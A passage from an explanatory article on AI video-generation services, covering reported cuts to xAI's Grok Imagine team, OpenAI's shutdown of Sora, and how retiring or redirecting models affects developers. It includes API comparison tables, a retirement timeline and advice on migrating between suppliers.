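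These summaries repeat one original report, so they don't confirm it independently. The reason given for the cuts also comes from unnamed people, not from SpaceX. It is still believable, because it fits what Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff in August and what the company has spent its money on since. It also resembles OpenAI's explanation for closing Sora. In both cases, a company short of some resource seems to have decided that video was not the best use of it.

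The service appears to be continuing. On 13 November, the day news of the layoffs spread, xAI updated its overview of image and video models and listed 1.5-lite as a new product. It was still publishing prices for version 1.5 at the end of the month. SpaceXSI's release notes list no retirement date for any of the video models.

Sora's history is a reason not to read too much into this. On 12 March, OpenAI's documentation made Sora look like a fast-growing service that the company was committed to. Engineers may also have finished 1.5-lite well before the layoffs, in which case its appearance in November reflects the old team's work rather than what the remaining staff can do.

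A small team can keep a finished model running for a long time, because serving customers requires no further training, but it is likely to postpone adding editing and extension to version 1.5. The EU's new rules also require a provider to keep responding as users find ways around its filters. SpaceX may have other employees who do this, but if the Imagine team was responsible, it lost staff less than a month before the ban on sexual deepfakes took effect.

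The service will most likely stay open and change little over the next few months. It is much harder to predict whether SpaceX will invest in another generation of video models, because Musk's priorities changed twice in 2026.

### What happens when a model is withdrawn

When a company retires a model, it can reject requests for it, as OpenAI did with Sora, or pass them to another model, as xAI did with one of its image generators. The two approaches cause different problems for software built on the old model.

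OpenAI gave Sora's developers six months, exactly the minimum that OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises for generally available models. In the column for recommended replacements, there was only a dash beside the Videos API and each of the five Sora model names. After 24 September, a program that still asked for a Sora clip could not get one. Its developer had to choose another company and rewrite the part of the program that ordered videos. A move to Grok Imagine would involve changes like these:

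| Task | Sora | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|
| Set the length | `seconds`, with a choice of 4, 8 or 12 at first | `duration`, any whole number from 1 to 15 |
| Set the picture size | `size`, such as `1280x720` | `aspect_ratio` and `resolution` |
| Recognise a finished job | `completed` | `done` |
| Change an earlier clip | Give its job number | Supply the video file |

A programmer could make these changes in a day or two. Getting equally good videos takes longer, because a prompt refined over months for Sora may work badly with another model. The developer has to test typical jobs again, count the usable clips and work out a new budget. Some material may be impossible to carry over. A studio that used Sora's reusable characters in a series can give another model pictures of them, but the characters may then look or move differently.

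Suppose the online shop had made videos for ten thousand products with Sora and then added five hundred new products after the closure. The new clips would probably differ in lighting and movement from the old ones. The shop would have to choose between accepting the mismatch and paying to remake the entire catalogue.

xAI avoided this kind of breakdown when it retired the image model grok-imagine-image-quality. It announced the change in September, and since 2 November a newer model, grok-imagine-image-2.0, has handled all requests for the old one. Developers didn't have to change anything, and the price per picture fell.

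This arrangement is better for many customers because their software keeps working overnight. But the new model can produce different pictures even when the program runs without errors. If the shop had chosen the old model because it showed leather accurately, it would have to check whether the new one does too. With no error to prompt that check, it might only learn of a problem when a customer returns a handbag because the colour was wrong.

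The lower price is also no saving if the share of usable pictures falls by the same proportion.

xAI runs the redirected requests at the new model's low quality setting. A developer who edits pictures may get better results by asking for the new model by name, because its automatic setting currently uses medium quality for edits. With xAI's Python kit, the reply also includes the name of the model that did the work. A program can compare that name with the one it asked for and alert the developer when they differ.

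The change can also affect video, because developers who animated the old model's stills now start from a different model's stills. xAI has not said which image model makes the opening still for text-to-video on version 1.5. If xAI replaced that model, the videos could change even though the video model kept its name.

Google has used both methods in 2026, with much less notice than OpenAI gave:

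| Retired model | Announced | Took effect | What happened to requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro | 24 March | 24 September | No replacement |
| Veo 3, in the Gemini API | 15 June | 30 June | Developers had to switch to Veo 3.1 |
| grok-imagine-image-quality | September | 2 November | A newer xAI model handles them |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 5 November | 3 December | Omni 1.2 Flash handles them |

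Developers who want certainty can check a supplier's documentation for an earliest retirement date and for dated versions that do not change. Google's cloud platform promises to keep Veo 3.1 until at least 4 May 2027, which is long enough to plan a project around. When OpenAI switched the name `sora-2` to a newer version in January, customers could keep the October version by requesting `sora-2-2025-10-06`. That protected them from an unannounced change in their videos, but not from the closure eight months later.

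The greatest risk for Grok Imagine's customers is losing the January model, the oldest of xAI's three video models and the only one that can edit or extend footage. If xAI redirected that model's requests to version 1.5 as it stood in November, customers could still generate new clips, but editing and extension jobs would fail.

A business that relies on those functions can prepare while the service is running by downloading its finished clips and keeping the prompts and source pictures that produced them. It can also put the code that connects to xAI in one place and run a few dozen of its usual jobs through a second supplier, such as Omni or Kling. At about 60 cents per clip, fifty trial edits would cost roughly $30.
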